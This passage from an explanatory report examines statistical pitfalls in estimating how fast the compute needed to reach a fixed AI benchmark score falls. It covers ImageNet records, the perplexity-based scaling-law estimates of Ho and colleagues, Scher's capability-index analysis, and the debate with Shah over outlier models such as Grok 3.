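The standard error of the slope is s / √Σ(x − x̄)², where s measures the scatter of the points around the line. To get s, we divide the sum of the squared vertical distances from the line (0.362 here) by the degrees of freedom and take the square root. Six points have four degrees of freedom, because a line can fit any two points exactly, leaving no scatter. So s is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.052.

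A 95% interval is the slope plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. In large samples the multiple is 1.96, but it grows quickly as the records run out:

| Records | Degrees of freedom | Multiple for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.3 |

For the six ImageNet records, the slope lies between −0.62 and −0.90, which means a halving time between 13.3 and 19.5 months.

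An analyst who did the same in April 2017 would have had three records: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet. The line through them gives a halving time of 17 months, with a 95% interval that runs from a halving every 5.6 months to a *doubling* every 16 months. The interval is this wide even though the line misses no point by more than a factor of 1.25 and looks like an excellent fit on a chart.

Even the six-record interval is too narrow. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval runs from 4 to 25 months, although they used about a hundred models. The six-record interval covers only the scatter of the points around a line. It leaves out uncertainty about the learning-rate schedule, AlexNet's slow final epochs and the choice of networks to test. It also assumes that the points' deviations from the line are independent, which they can't be, because each record has to lie below the one before it. A slope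 that differs significantly from zero also means little, since a list of records can only slope downwards.

### Underestimated models set records

A running minimum favours models whose compute was underestimated, and the more models an analyst collects, the larger the biggest underestimate is likely to be.

Suppose that methods never improve and every model that reaches the target truly needs 100 units of compute, but the analyst's estimates have random errors. In the first case the errors match Epoch AI's Confident label (90% of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the true value), and in the second its Likely label (a factor of 10). The table shows the typical lowest estimate (the geometric mean, assuming log-normal errors).

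| Models collected | Lowest estimate, Confident | Lowest estimate, Likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 46 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 7 |
| 50 | 22 | 4 |

If the analyst collects 20 models over two years, compute seems to fall 3.5-fold with Confident errors, a halving time of about 13 months. That is faster than the measured ImageNet trend, even though compute has not actually fallen. With Likely errors, the apparent fall is 14-fold, or 3.7-fold per year.

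The bias grows more slowly as the list gets longer. Going from 20 models to 50 lowers the Confident minimum by a further factor of only 1.3. If methods really are improving, old models also become unlikely to hold the record, so the bias roughly levels off unless the number of new models a year keeps rising. But the first model in a series sets a record however high its estimate is, while later models need low estimates to set one. The false drop therefore comes mostly at the start, and it distorts the fit most when the series is short.

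Hernandez and Brown's results are fairly safe from errors in compute figures, because they counted the operations and epochs of their own training runs. Such errors are a serious problem in datasets of published models. In an extreme case, two wrong database entries once pushed estimates of catch-up progress to a factor of 200 per year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* splits a model's score into contributions from its compute, its developer, and progress shared by all developers, plus a remainder specific to the model. A record-setting model tends to have a large positive remainder, which mixes real efficiency with luck and errors in the compute figure. Selecting for real efficiency is legitimate, because fixed-score compute is by definition the minimum needed to reach the score. But if developers publish ten times as many models without improving their methods,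 the best of them will probably need less compute, and the fitted line will fall.

### Records close together in time

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took around 5 times less compute to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues warn that a careless analyst would annualize this to a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million. If the gap had been two months, the same ratio would give 5⁶, or 15,625. Epoch AI mentions another line with a slope of 30,000 times a year, and doubts that the GPT-5 case reflects real progress in software.

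This happens because the slope's standard error shrinks as the dates spread out. It is inversely proportional to the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², which is 33.8 for the ImageNet records but only 0.014 for three records one month apart. With the same errors in compute, the slope from those three records is about 49 times as uncertain.

Dating errors also matter more when the records are close together. Hernandez and Brown give a halving time of 25 days for OpenAI's Dota 2 systems, from a 5-fold gain in two months. OpenAI's announcement of the study gives the interval as three months, which makes the halving time 39 days and reduces the implied yearly gain from 15,625-fold to 625-fold.

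The public list of records has a more systematic error, giving the right day and year but the wrong month for three papers. It dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, but the paper appeared online on 10 December. It dates GNMT to 26 January 2016 instead of 26 September, and the Transformer to 12 January 2017 instead of 12 June. GNMT and the Transformer were therefore 8.5 months apart rather than a year. With the correct dates, the 9-fold gain between them is equivalent to 22-fold a year, and the halving time falls from 4 months to 2.7.

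ResNet-50 and EfficientNet were about three and a half years apart rather than four, and Hernandez and Brown also use three and a half years when they discuss inference. With that gap, their 10-fold gain at ResNet-50's accuracy gives a halving time of 12.5 months instead of 17, or about 15 months if the true gain was 7-fold. The list of AlexNet-level results also misdates ShuffleNet v2, whose paper appeared online on 30 July 2018 rather than 30 June, but correcting the date changes the fitted halving time by only a few days.

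### The first record

The first model to reach a target always counts as a record, however much compute it used. It is also the earliest point in the fit, and points at the ends have the most influence on the slope.

Suppose efficient models need 100 units of compute to reach some score at the start, 58 after six months and 33 after a year, a 3-fold fall per year. If the first developer used 1,000 units, the records are 1,000, 58 and 33, and the fitted line falls 30-fold a year. The lowest published compute for that score did fall that much, but most of the fall came from removing the first model's inefficiency, which can't be repeated in the second year.

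Long series suffer less. If AlexNet had used twice as much compute, the ImageNet halving time would be 13.6 months instead of 15.8.

A dataset that starts late creates the same fault even when the first model was efficient. Suppose the data begin in 2023 with a model that scored 20 and took 100 units of compute to train. A weaker model had already scored 5 with 5 units, but the analyst doesn't know its compute, so it isn't in the data. Two years later, a new model scores 5 with 1 unit. The analyst calculates that the compute needed to score 5 fell 100-fold, or 10-fold a year, when it actually fell 5-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

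GPT-4 is often the starting point for several targets at once. On the Artificial Analysis index, it can fill that role for targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because it scores 21.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 8.3, has no compute estimate. The score bands that Ho, Denain and colleagues use prevent this, because a strong model doesn't count towards a low band.

### The last record

A record stands until someone breaks it, so the last interval in any series is incomplete. The analyst knows that the next record has not come yet but not when it will. Statisticians call this censoring.

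In March 2017, the ImageNet series had two records, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The line between them gives a halving time of 13 months, but it leaves out the two and a half years after September 2014 in which nothing beat GoogLeNet. Counting those years as time without progress gives 27 months. MobileNet broke the record a few weeks later, and the eventual fit to six records gave 15.8 months, between the two earlier estimates.

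A simple approach is to report both the rate fitted through the records and the rate measured up to the present day. The first is too fast if the field has stalled, and the second is too slow if a new record is about to arrive.

The second rate makes sense only if somebody is still looking for records. The ImageNet series stops at EfficientNet, and extending it to October 2026 would give a halving time of 31 months, but that would reflect missing data rather than a slowdown. Compute estimates also take time to appear, and for some closed models they never do. The last few months of a language-model series can look flat because the record-setting models aren't in the database yet.

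### Neighbouring targets share models

An analyst can repeat the fit at many target scores, but one low-compute model can set the record at several of them. If its compute figure is too low, the error lowers several of the fitted lines.

The bands of Ho, Denain and colleagues also share models. They moved a band of 0.3 units along the capability scale in steps of 0.1, so neighbouring bands share two-thirds of their range. From lowest to highest, the ten bands with enough records gave yearly reductions of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2 times. The reductions of 400 and 300 times come from neighbouring bands, 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6, so they probably rest on many of the same models and aren't independent estimates. The next band up, 1.4–1.7, gave a reduction of 10 times.

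A set of non-overlapping bands can include at most four of the ten. One such set gives 5, 400, 40 and 2, with a median of about 14 on a logarithmic scale. Another gives 3, 10, 20 and 2, with a median of about 5.5 on the same scale.

For a rough sense of how little the extra targets add, suppose ten estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Their average is then only as precise as

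10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent estimates. An analyst who treated them as ten separate measurements would report an interval nearly three times too narrow.

### Remedies

Leaving out one record at a time shows how much the slope depends on any single model. The analyst has to rebuild the record list after each removal, because a model that the removed record had beaten may now count as a record itself. The table gives the results for the ImageNet series, with records drawn from all sixteen networks that Hernandez and Brown compared and replacements dated by when their papers appeared online.

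| Record removed | Models that join the list | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.8 months |
| AlexNet | VGG-11 | 11.8 months |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-18, SqueezeNet | 14.4 months |
| MobileNet v1 | None | 15.6 months |
| ShuffleNet v1 | MobileNet v2 | 16.5 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | None | 15.6 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | None | 15.9 months |

Removing AlexNet without rebuilding the list of records would give a slower decline, with a halving time of 17.0 months. Rebuilding the list gives a much faster decline, because the series then starts with VGG-11, which needed 368 petaFLOP, followed two weeks later by GoogLeNet, which needed 61. So changing the baseline of even a careful study can introduce both an inefficient first model and two records close together. Removing other records makes little difference.

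A leave-one-out check can't detect an error that several models share, such as the step schedule that put many networks over the target at epoch 31. It can also miss two bad entries at the same target, because removing the first makes the second the record.

Resampling can include the uncertainty in the compute figures:

1. Draw models at random from the full dataset, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
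2. Multiply each compute figure by a random error of the size that its confidence label implies.
3. Rebuild the record list and fit the line.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the middle 95% of the slopes.

Errors in the compute estimates can widen the interval a lot. If the six ImageNet figures had errors as large as Epoch AI's Confident label allows, those errors alone would put the halving time anywhere between about 11 and 28 months, even with the record list fixed. Samples that produce only one record have no slope, and the analyst should report how many there were instead of just dropping them.

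But resampling adds to the selection bias. In the example with 20 models that all need 100 units, the lowest Confident estimate was typically 29. Step 2 adds a second error to the first, which lowers the smallest figure in the resampled data to about 17. The analyst could correct for this further drop by multiplying the original estimate by 29/17, but that gives only about 49, still far below 100. Resampling is better for judging how wide the interval should be than for finding its centre.

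Requiring a minimum time span between records removes most of the absurd slopes. The ratio between two Confident compute figures is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 either way, and that uncertainty affects the yearly factor less when the records are further apart.

| Time between records | Yearly factor uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 month | about 125 million |
| 6 months | 22 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
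| 2 years | 2.2 |
| 4 years | 1.5 |

Five records spanning two years would be a sensible minimum. Ho, Denain and colleagues required at least three records. Three leave only one degree of freedom, but few language-model series could meet a stricter rule.

Requiring a minimum number of records also introduces a bias, because it excludes any target at which nobody has beaten the first model. Ho, Denain and colleagues' results include bands starting at every tenth of a unit from 0.8 to 2.1 except four, which presumably had fewer than three records. If compute had not fallen at all in those four, the median yearly reduction across all fourteen would be a factor of about 4 instead of 10. The missing bands may instead have had too few models, but a reader can't tell unless the analyst lists the rejected targets.

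Taking the median across targets limits the effect of a few extreme slopes. The average of the ten yearly reductions above is 79, mostly because of the 400 and the 300, while the median is 10. Epoch AI suggests focusing on the median for this reason, though it concedes in its newsletter that the outliers undermine trust in the whole approach. The median can't correct a fault that affects most of the targets, such as a dataset that starts late, and it helps little when one model with underestimated compute sets the last record at six targets out of ten.

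### A reporting checklist

A published halving time should come with:

- the target score, the version of the benchmark or index, and every other target the analyst tried, including those with too few records to fit;
- the name, date, compute figure and confidence label of each record-setting model, and the number of models that competed for the records;
- the time from the first record to the last, and from the last record to the day the analyst collected the data;
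- the slope with its interval, the degrees of freedom, and a statement of whether the interval includes errors in compute;
- the endpoint rate beside the fitted one;
- the range of slopes from leaving out each record in turn, with the list rebuilt each time;
- for a summary across several targets, the median and the number of targets that share no models.

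## Language-model perplexity, 2012 to 2023

Researchers have long tested language models on Penn Treebank, which contains mostly newspaper articles, and on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which come from Wikipedia. The two WikiText datasets share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Developers reported perplexity on these datasets for models ranging from the recurrent networks of 2012, which read one word at a time and carry a running memory, to the large transformers of 2023. No other language test covers so many years. Perplexity can also be calculated directly from the loss, and researchers already had formulas for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow.

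Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They excluded models that used distillation, architecture search or retrieval. About 231 models had a usable perplexity, publication date, parameter count and dataset size.

### Direct estimates at three scores

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues try a method close to the ImageNet one. They take three well-known models, find later models with similar perplexity, and fit a line to the compute these models used. They give the ranges as losses, which the table converts to perplexities.

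| Reference model | Perplexity range | Halving time | Times less compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 2019) | 17.6 to 21.3 | 14.9 months | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 16.3 to 18.7 | 5.9 months | 4.1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 6.5 to 10.2 | 6.9 months | 3.3 |

The first two ranges overlap, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. The accompanying text gives the decline as 5-fold to 100-fold per year, which can't be right, because those rates mean halving times of 5.2 and 1.8 months. The 5-fold and 100-fold figures do fit as totals over about three years.

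The ranges are also wide. By the paper's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the Gopher range spans more than four years of progress. A narrower range would contain too few models with known compute to fit a line.

The scores aren't fully comparable either. The table below lists differences that Ho and colleagues found in other studies and converts each one to years of progress at 10% a year.

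| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into smaller pieces | about 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% lower (8.27 to 5.59) | 3.7 years |
| Undoing formatting quirks in WikiText-103 | about 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving the test window in larger steps, so that many words have little text before them | up to about 10% higher | 0.9 years |

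Early models were often trained only on the benchmark's training text, which closely resembles the test. Later models were trained on far larger collections of web text, which may or may not include Wikipedia. GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, which made its perplexity worse than it would otherwise have been. Some of the rapid fall since GPT-2 in the compute needed to reach a given perplexity may therefore come from later developers including Wikipedia in their training data.

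### One equation for all the models

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues fit a single equation to all the models, so they don't need several models with the same score. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from too small a model, and the second is the error from too little text. The original law also includes a constant for the lowest possible loss, but Ho and colleagues dropped it because they couldn't estimate its value from their data.

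They then let both terms shrink steadily with the publication date, t years after a reference date:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Each benchmark has its own A and B, and the other four numbers are the same for all models. The equation can therefore compare a 2014 model with a 2022 model even if their sizes and perplexities differ.

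To turn the result back into compute, ask how much more text would have lowered the loss as much as a year of better methods did. The second term shrinks by e^(−b) in a year, and multiplying D by e^(b/β) would shrink it equally. The same reasoning applies to parameters. The fitted values are α = 0.068, β = 0.040, a = 0.004 and b = 0.036, so after one year

text needed: e^(0.036/0.040) = 2.46 times less

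parameters needed: e^(0.004/0.068) = 1.06 times fewer

compute needed: 2.46 × 1.06 = 2.6 times less

The last line follows from the 6ND rule. If the compute needed falls 2.6-fold each year, it halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on resampled data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to needing 1.8 to 6.3 times less compute each year. Two of the three direct estimates fall within it, and the third, 14.9 months, is just outside.

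The split of the gain between text and parameters is much less reliable than the total gain. The intervals for a and b both include zero, and when one is high in a resample, the other tends to be low. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters instead.

Adding a term for transformers to the equation gives an estimate that they need 7.2 times less compute than earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate. Hernandez and Brown found a much larger gain in translation, 61-fold, but that figure also includes three years of other improvements.

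Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues report no gain of even 10,000 times in their dataset. They think this is unsurprising, since early researchers didn't train models with huge amounts of compute that later models could match with far less. The long-run total therefore depends on the equation's estimates for models that nobody trained.

### How much the choices matter

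Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation. They fitted each variant to all the models but one, predicted the omitted model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted models' losses. Ho and colleagues also reran the estimate under different assumptions.

| Version | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
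| Preferred | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best variants combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Allowing for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Allowing for similar models in the same paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Counting repeated passes, dropping models with unknown epochs | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Counting repeated passes, assuming one epoch if unknown | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Leaving out transformers | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

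The result for vocabulary size suggests that tokenisation doesn't cause the trend. Most models tested on the same benchmark split the text in similar ways.

Epochs are a bigger problem because the preferred version sets D to the size of the dataset and ignores repeated passes, which understates the compute of some models. Counting the repeats is closer to fixed-score compute as defined here, and gives a halving time of 3.5 months, or 11 times less compute a year, for the models whose epochs are known. This excludes about 90 models and leaves a very wide interval, so it is weak evidence for a faster rate. Assuming a single epoch for the excluded models brings the halving time back to 9.1 months but reintroduces some of the original error.

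Adjusting for context length could instead lengthen the estimated halving time. By the paper's rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Subtracting that contribution would raise the halving time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months. Ho and colleagues treat longer contexts as arguably part of algorithmic progress, which is reasonable because several of the period's main inventions made them practical.

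They also tested whether the rate of progress changed by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterward, but other cutoff years showed only slight differences, and they don't see strong evidence of an acceleration.

### The revised interval

Ho and colleagues reported different numbers in the version of the paper published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Their preferred equation now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. All the variants together give 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Ho and colleagues call this a 95% interval in the text but a 90% interval in the abstract, where they round it to "2 to 22 months". The abstract still gives a halving time of about 8 months.

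In February 2026, Epoch AI listed the result as a 3-fold reduction in compute per year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Those limits correspond to halving times of 22 months and 2 months. Epoch AI attributed the wider interval to updated data. It also said that Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, had found a bug in the original code, but that the bug didn't change the numbers much.

The new interval represents the uncertainty better than the old one because it reflects disagreement between equations as well as scatter around one of them. But it is too wide to be of much use, since the compute needed for a given perplexity could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 4,000 after two years. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in it.

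### Laboratories with different algorithms

The equation assumes that everyone's methods are equally good on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

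If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The equation has no term for the difference in algorithms between laboratories, so β includes the effect of better algorithms as well as the effect of text, and is too high. A year of better methods then seems equivalent to less extra text than it really is, and the measured rate of progress, b/β, is too low.

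If laboratories with good algorithms use less text because they can already beat their rivals without more, two models trained on very different amounts of text can have a similar loss. Text then appears to have little effect, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

Whitfill simulated this using the real dataset sizes and dates from the paper. He set the true rate of progress in the use of text at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a laboratory's algorithms and its dataset size. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The 93% estimate is close to the 90% that the fitted values above imply (0.036/0.040). He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

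Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale give a β of about 0.37, and laboratories' choices can't bias these experiments. Ho and colleagues' β is 0.040, about nine times smaller. If b stays the same and the experimental β is right, progress in the use of text falls from 2.5 times a year to about 1.1 times, and the halving time rises from 9 months to 7 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

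One such reason is that only one of the two equations includes a floor. In the experimental scaling law, the exponent of 0.37 describes how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues' equation has no floor, so its exponent of 0.040 describes the whole loss, which has to shrink more slowly in proportion. They tested a version with a floor and got nearly the same exponents, but the fitted floor was about zero, so they couldn't tell from this test what a substantial floor would do. They attribute the gap instead to the size of their models, most of which used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. The factor of nine therefore probably overstates Whitfill's bias, but nobody has shown that the bias is small. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho agrees that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and calls the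 criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A list of record-setting models doesn't need this assumption, although it misses any laboratory with excellent algorithms that trains only very large models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, partly avoid the bias by measuring the effect of compute within two families of models that share methods, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Within a family, doubling the training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They divide the horizon's growth rate by this effect to find how fast compute would have had to grow without better methods, then subtract the actual growth rate of compute, all in logarithms. This gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year,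 with an interval from 1.9 to 37 times.

That is close to the perplexity estimate, although the two have little data in common. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the estimated effect of compute comes from only two families and both intervals are wide.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the next word, so it misses most of the gains from post-training, better prompting and search. Ho and colleagues say their estimate covers only pretraining.

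The limits of perplexity as a measure of progress mattered less in 2012, when the best language models struggled to write coherent sentences, than by 2023, and they have mattered more since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also includes an article on how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. A perplexity test on Wikipedia articles would miss most of the gain from reasoning and post-training.

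Estimates that include post-training are mostly guesswork. The main published rate that Epoch AI knows of is an informal estimate from Anthropic of 3-fold a year, given without reasoning. Ho guesses that pretraining and post-training together reduce the compute needed about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and says he might give a different figure on another day.

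## General-capability scores, 2023 to 2026

Capability indices cover skills that perplexity misses, such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. By late 2025, enough models had both an index score and a compute estimate for analysts to directly identify the models that reached a given score with the least compute, as Hernandez and Brown did on ImageNet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a similar method and found a median factor of about 10 per year, but considered the estimate unreliable and put it in an appendix.

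### A line for every fifth point

For MIRI's analysis, Aaron Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, a few of which he corrected, with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, using data from 17 December 2025. The index was then at version 3.0, a plain average of ten tests. He set targets every 5 points from 5 to 65 and fitted a line through the record-setting models at each one. His main results use only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels Confident or Likely.

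| Target score | Models that reach it | Records | Months from first to last record | Times less compute a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 29 | 15.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 13 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 28 | 10.9 | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 28 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 12 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 7.7 | 25.9 | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 7.7 | 16.5 | 8 |
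| 45 | 15 | 6 | 6.7 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | | | 0 |

Scher gives the median of the table's twelve yearly factors as 16 and their weighted mean, taken on the logarithms, as 57, which he rounds to 60. He chose the weights by judgement, giving more to levels with many records and less to the lowest levels, where the data lack the weak models that came before GPT-4. Using logarithms matters a great deal here, because a plain average of the twelve factors is about 2,500, nearly all of it from the level at 45.

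We can learn almost nothing from the levels at 50, 55 and 60. At 50, the two records came 36 days apart and the later model used about 7% less compute. At 55 and 60, the reductions were 27% and 23%. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in a single Confident estimate, so compute could easily have increased at any of these levels. Scher left the three levels out of the weighted mean, but they count towards the median.

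### The level at 45

Scher's slopes are in powers of ten per year, so the 30,000-fold rate at 45 is a slope of 4.48. Multiplying each slope by its weight and adding up the nine levels gives 119.5, and the weights add up to 68:

119.5 / 68 = 1.76, and 10^1.76 = 57

The level at 45 supplies 8 × 4.48 = 35.8 of that total, or 30%, with only 12% of the weight. Without it,

(119.5 − 35.8) / (68 − 8) = 1.39, and 10^1.39 = 25

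Dropping the next steepest level too, the one at 25, brings the mean down to 17, about the same as the median.

The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, a very large model that xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. Scher cites this as an example of how the method can mislead, because algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. The fitted compute falls about 325-fold over the line's span of less than seven months.

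His weights depend on the number of records but not the time they span, so a line covering less than seven months counts as much as the 28-month line at 15. Weighting each of the nine levels by its time span instead gives a mean of just under 30 times a year.

The estimate for a score of 20 is the best supported in the table. It has the most records, covers more than two years, and starts with GPT-4, whose score of 21.5 is only slightly above the target. Its rate is a factor of 8.6 a year, the lowest of the nine, but that rate depends on a compute figure for GPT-4 that comes from second-hand reports.

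### Changing the data

Scher repeated the analysis with all the compute estimates, including the weakest, and then with only the Confident ones. He also removed each record in turn and rebuilt the list, to check whether a few unusual models determined the slopes. The table gives the yearly factors for the nine weighted levels.

| Target score | Main result | Slowest with one record removed | Fastest with one record removed | Confident estimates only |
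|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 22 | 3 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million | 1.2 |
| 15 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 33 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 33 | 40 |
| 25 | 210 | 50 | 320 | 270 |
| 30 | 17 | 14 | 26 | 10 |
| 35 | 26 | 21 | 9,500 | 19 |
| 40 | 17 | 9 | 17,000 | 17 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 | 19,000 |

Scher concludes that outliers aren't the main reason for the fast rates, because the slowest results are still high. The data support this fairly well. Using only the slowest result at each level gives a median of 9 and a weighted mean of 22, which falls to 11 if the level at 45 is also excluded. Even this deliberately pessimistic estimate is about three times the yearly factor that Ho and colleagues found for perplexity.

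The individual rows are much less stable. Using only Confident estimates removes GPT-4, and the rate at a target score of 20 rises from 9 to 40 while the rate at 10 falls from 70 to almost nothing. The rate for a single target therefore depends heavily on the target, even one chosen in advance.

The summary figures vary less than the individual rows across the three analyses. The weighted mean is 57 in the main analysis, 55 with every estimate included and 47 with only the Confident ones. The median varies more, at 16, 70 and 13. It rises to 70 because of the four highest levels, where including the weaker estimates makes Grok 4 the first model to reach the score. Smaller models reached those levels within weeks, so the four rates range from 145 million to 2.65 × 10¹⁶ times a year. On the nine weighted levels alone, the medians are 17, 17 and 19.

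Artificial Analysis labelled some of the scores, mostly for older models, as estimates awaiting its own tests, and didn't explain how it made them. After a reader objected, Scher ran the analysis on models from July 2024 onwards, which mostly have proper test results, and got a median of 17 and a weighted mean of 71.

He had no such remedy for the mix of tests. Version 3.0 gave a large share of the score to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and hardly anyone trained models for that in 2023. A 2025 model can therefore match GPT-4's total with less compute partly because its developers trained it for those tasks. Scher accepts that this biases the comparison against old models, but he thinks judging new models on outdated tests may be no better.

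As a rough outside check, Scher fitted the same kind of lines to the price of using a model. The price per token for a given score fell 82-fold a year by his weighted mean and 37-fold by the median. But newer models often generate many more tokens per answer, so the price per token falls faster than the price per answer. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Scher cites, adjusted for this and found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. Scher takes the price evidence as a small reason to lower his estimate for training.

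### Two Qwen models again

Scher tested the 57-fold rate on the two Alibaba models compared earlier, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about 7.5 months apart. At 57 times a year, the newer model's 11-fold saving in training compute should take

12 × ln 11 / ln 57 = 7.1 months

The observed gap fits this closely. An 11-fold saving would have taken 10.4 months if compute needs fell 16-fold a year, and 26 months if they fell 3-fold a year. The pair achieved it in 7.5 months, a rate of about 46-fold a year (11^(12/7.5)). The rate for matching the older model's score would be somewhat higher, because the newer model exceeded that score.

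Part of the advantage comes from reasoning, which only the newer model does. Scher compared the base versions, before post-training, on a different set of benchmarks and found that their scores were very close. So reasoning can't explain most of the 11-fold reduction in compute. Synthetic text from earlier Qwen models may explain some of it.

This is good evidence that gains of this size happen, but weaker evidence about the usual rate. Scher chose two models that were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, and seven months is a short time for measuring a yearly rate.

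### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, made the most detailed criticism in the online discussion of Scher's analysis. He argued that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. Many people believe that their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models look efficient by comparison. He expected the method to give rates like those in earlier work if those two models were excluded.

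Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at the level of 25, and that other models influence the slope there more. Removing Grok 3 leaves a rate of about 3,300 at the level of 45. Neither model appears at the levels of 30, 35 and 40, where the rates are still 17, 26 and 17. He then reran everything without the two models and got a weighted mean of 44 and a median of 16.

Shah accepted that his claim was wrong. He added that a fall from 57 to 44 was large for two models, and guessed that Grok 3 caused all of it. Replacing the slope of 4.48 at 45 with 3.52 lowers the weighted mean by 8 × 0.96 / 68 = 0.11, from 1.76 to about 1.64, which accounts for the whole change, as he guessed.

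He also noticed another influential model, EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, on the line at 25, and said he had no idea what was going on with it. The Korean company LG released this very small model on 15 July 2025. The lines at 15, 20 and 25 all have their last record on that date, so the model is probably the end point of all three, which together carry 26 of the 68 units of weight. Removing a single record can lower the rate at 25 from 210 to as little as 50, but it changes the other two rates far less.

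OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and would have been the first model at the 45 level, but it has no reliable compute estimate. Scher conceded that if o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the true slope at 45 is less steep. Shah was less worried, because he expects missing closed models to make a measured rate too low more often than too high. That seems right when the missing model is late in a series, but a missing first model, such as o1, makes the measured rate too high.

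Scher and Shah eventually agreed that a factor of 3 per year is too low for catch-up progress. Shah called factors of 16 to 26 per year reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, for what Scher was measuring. They still disagreed on several points.

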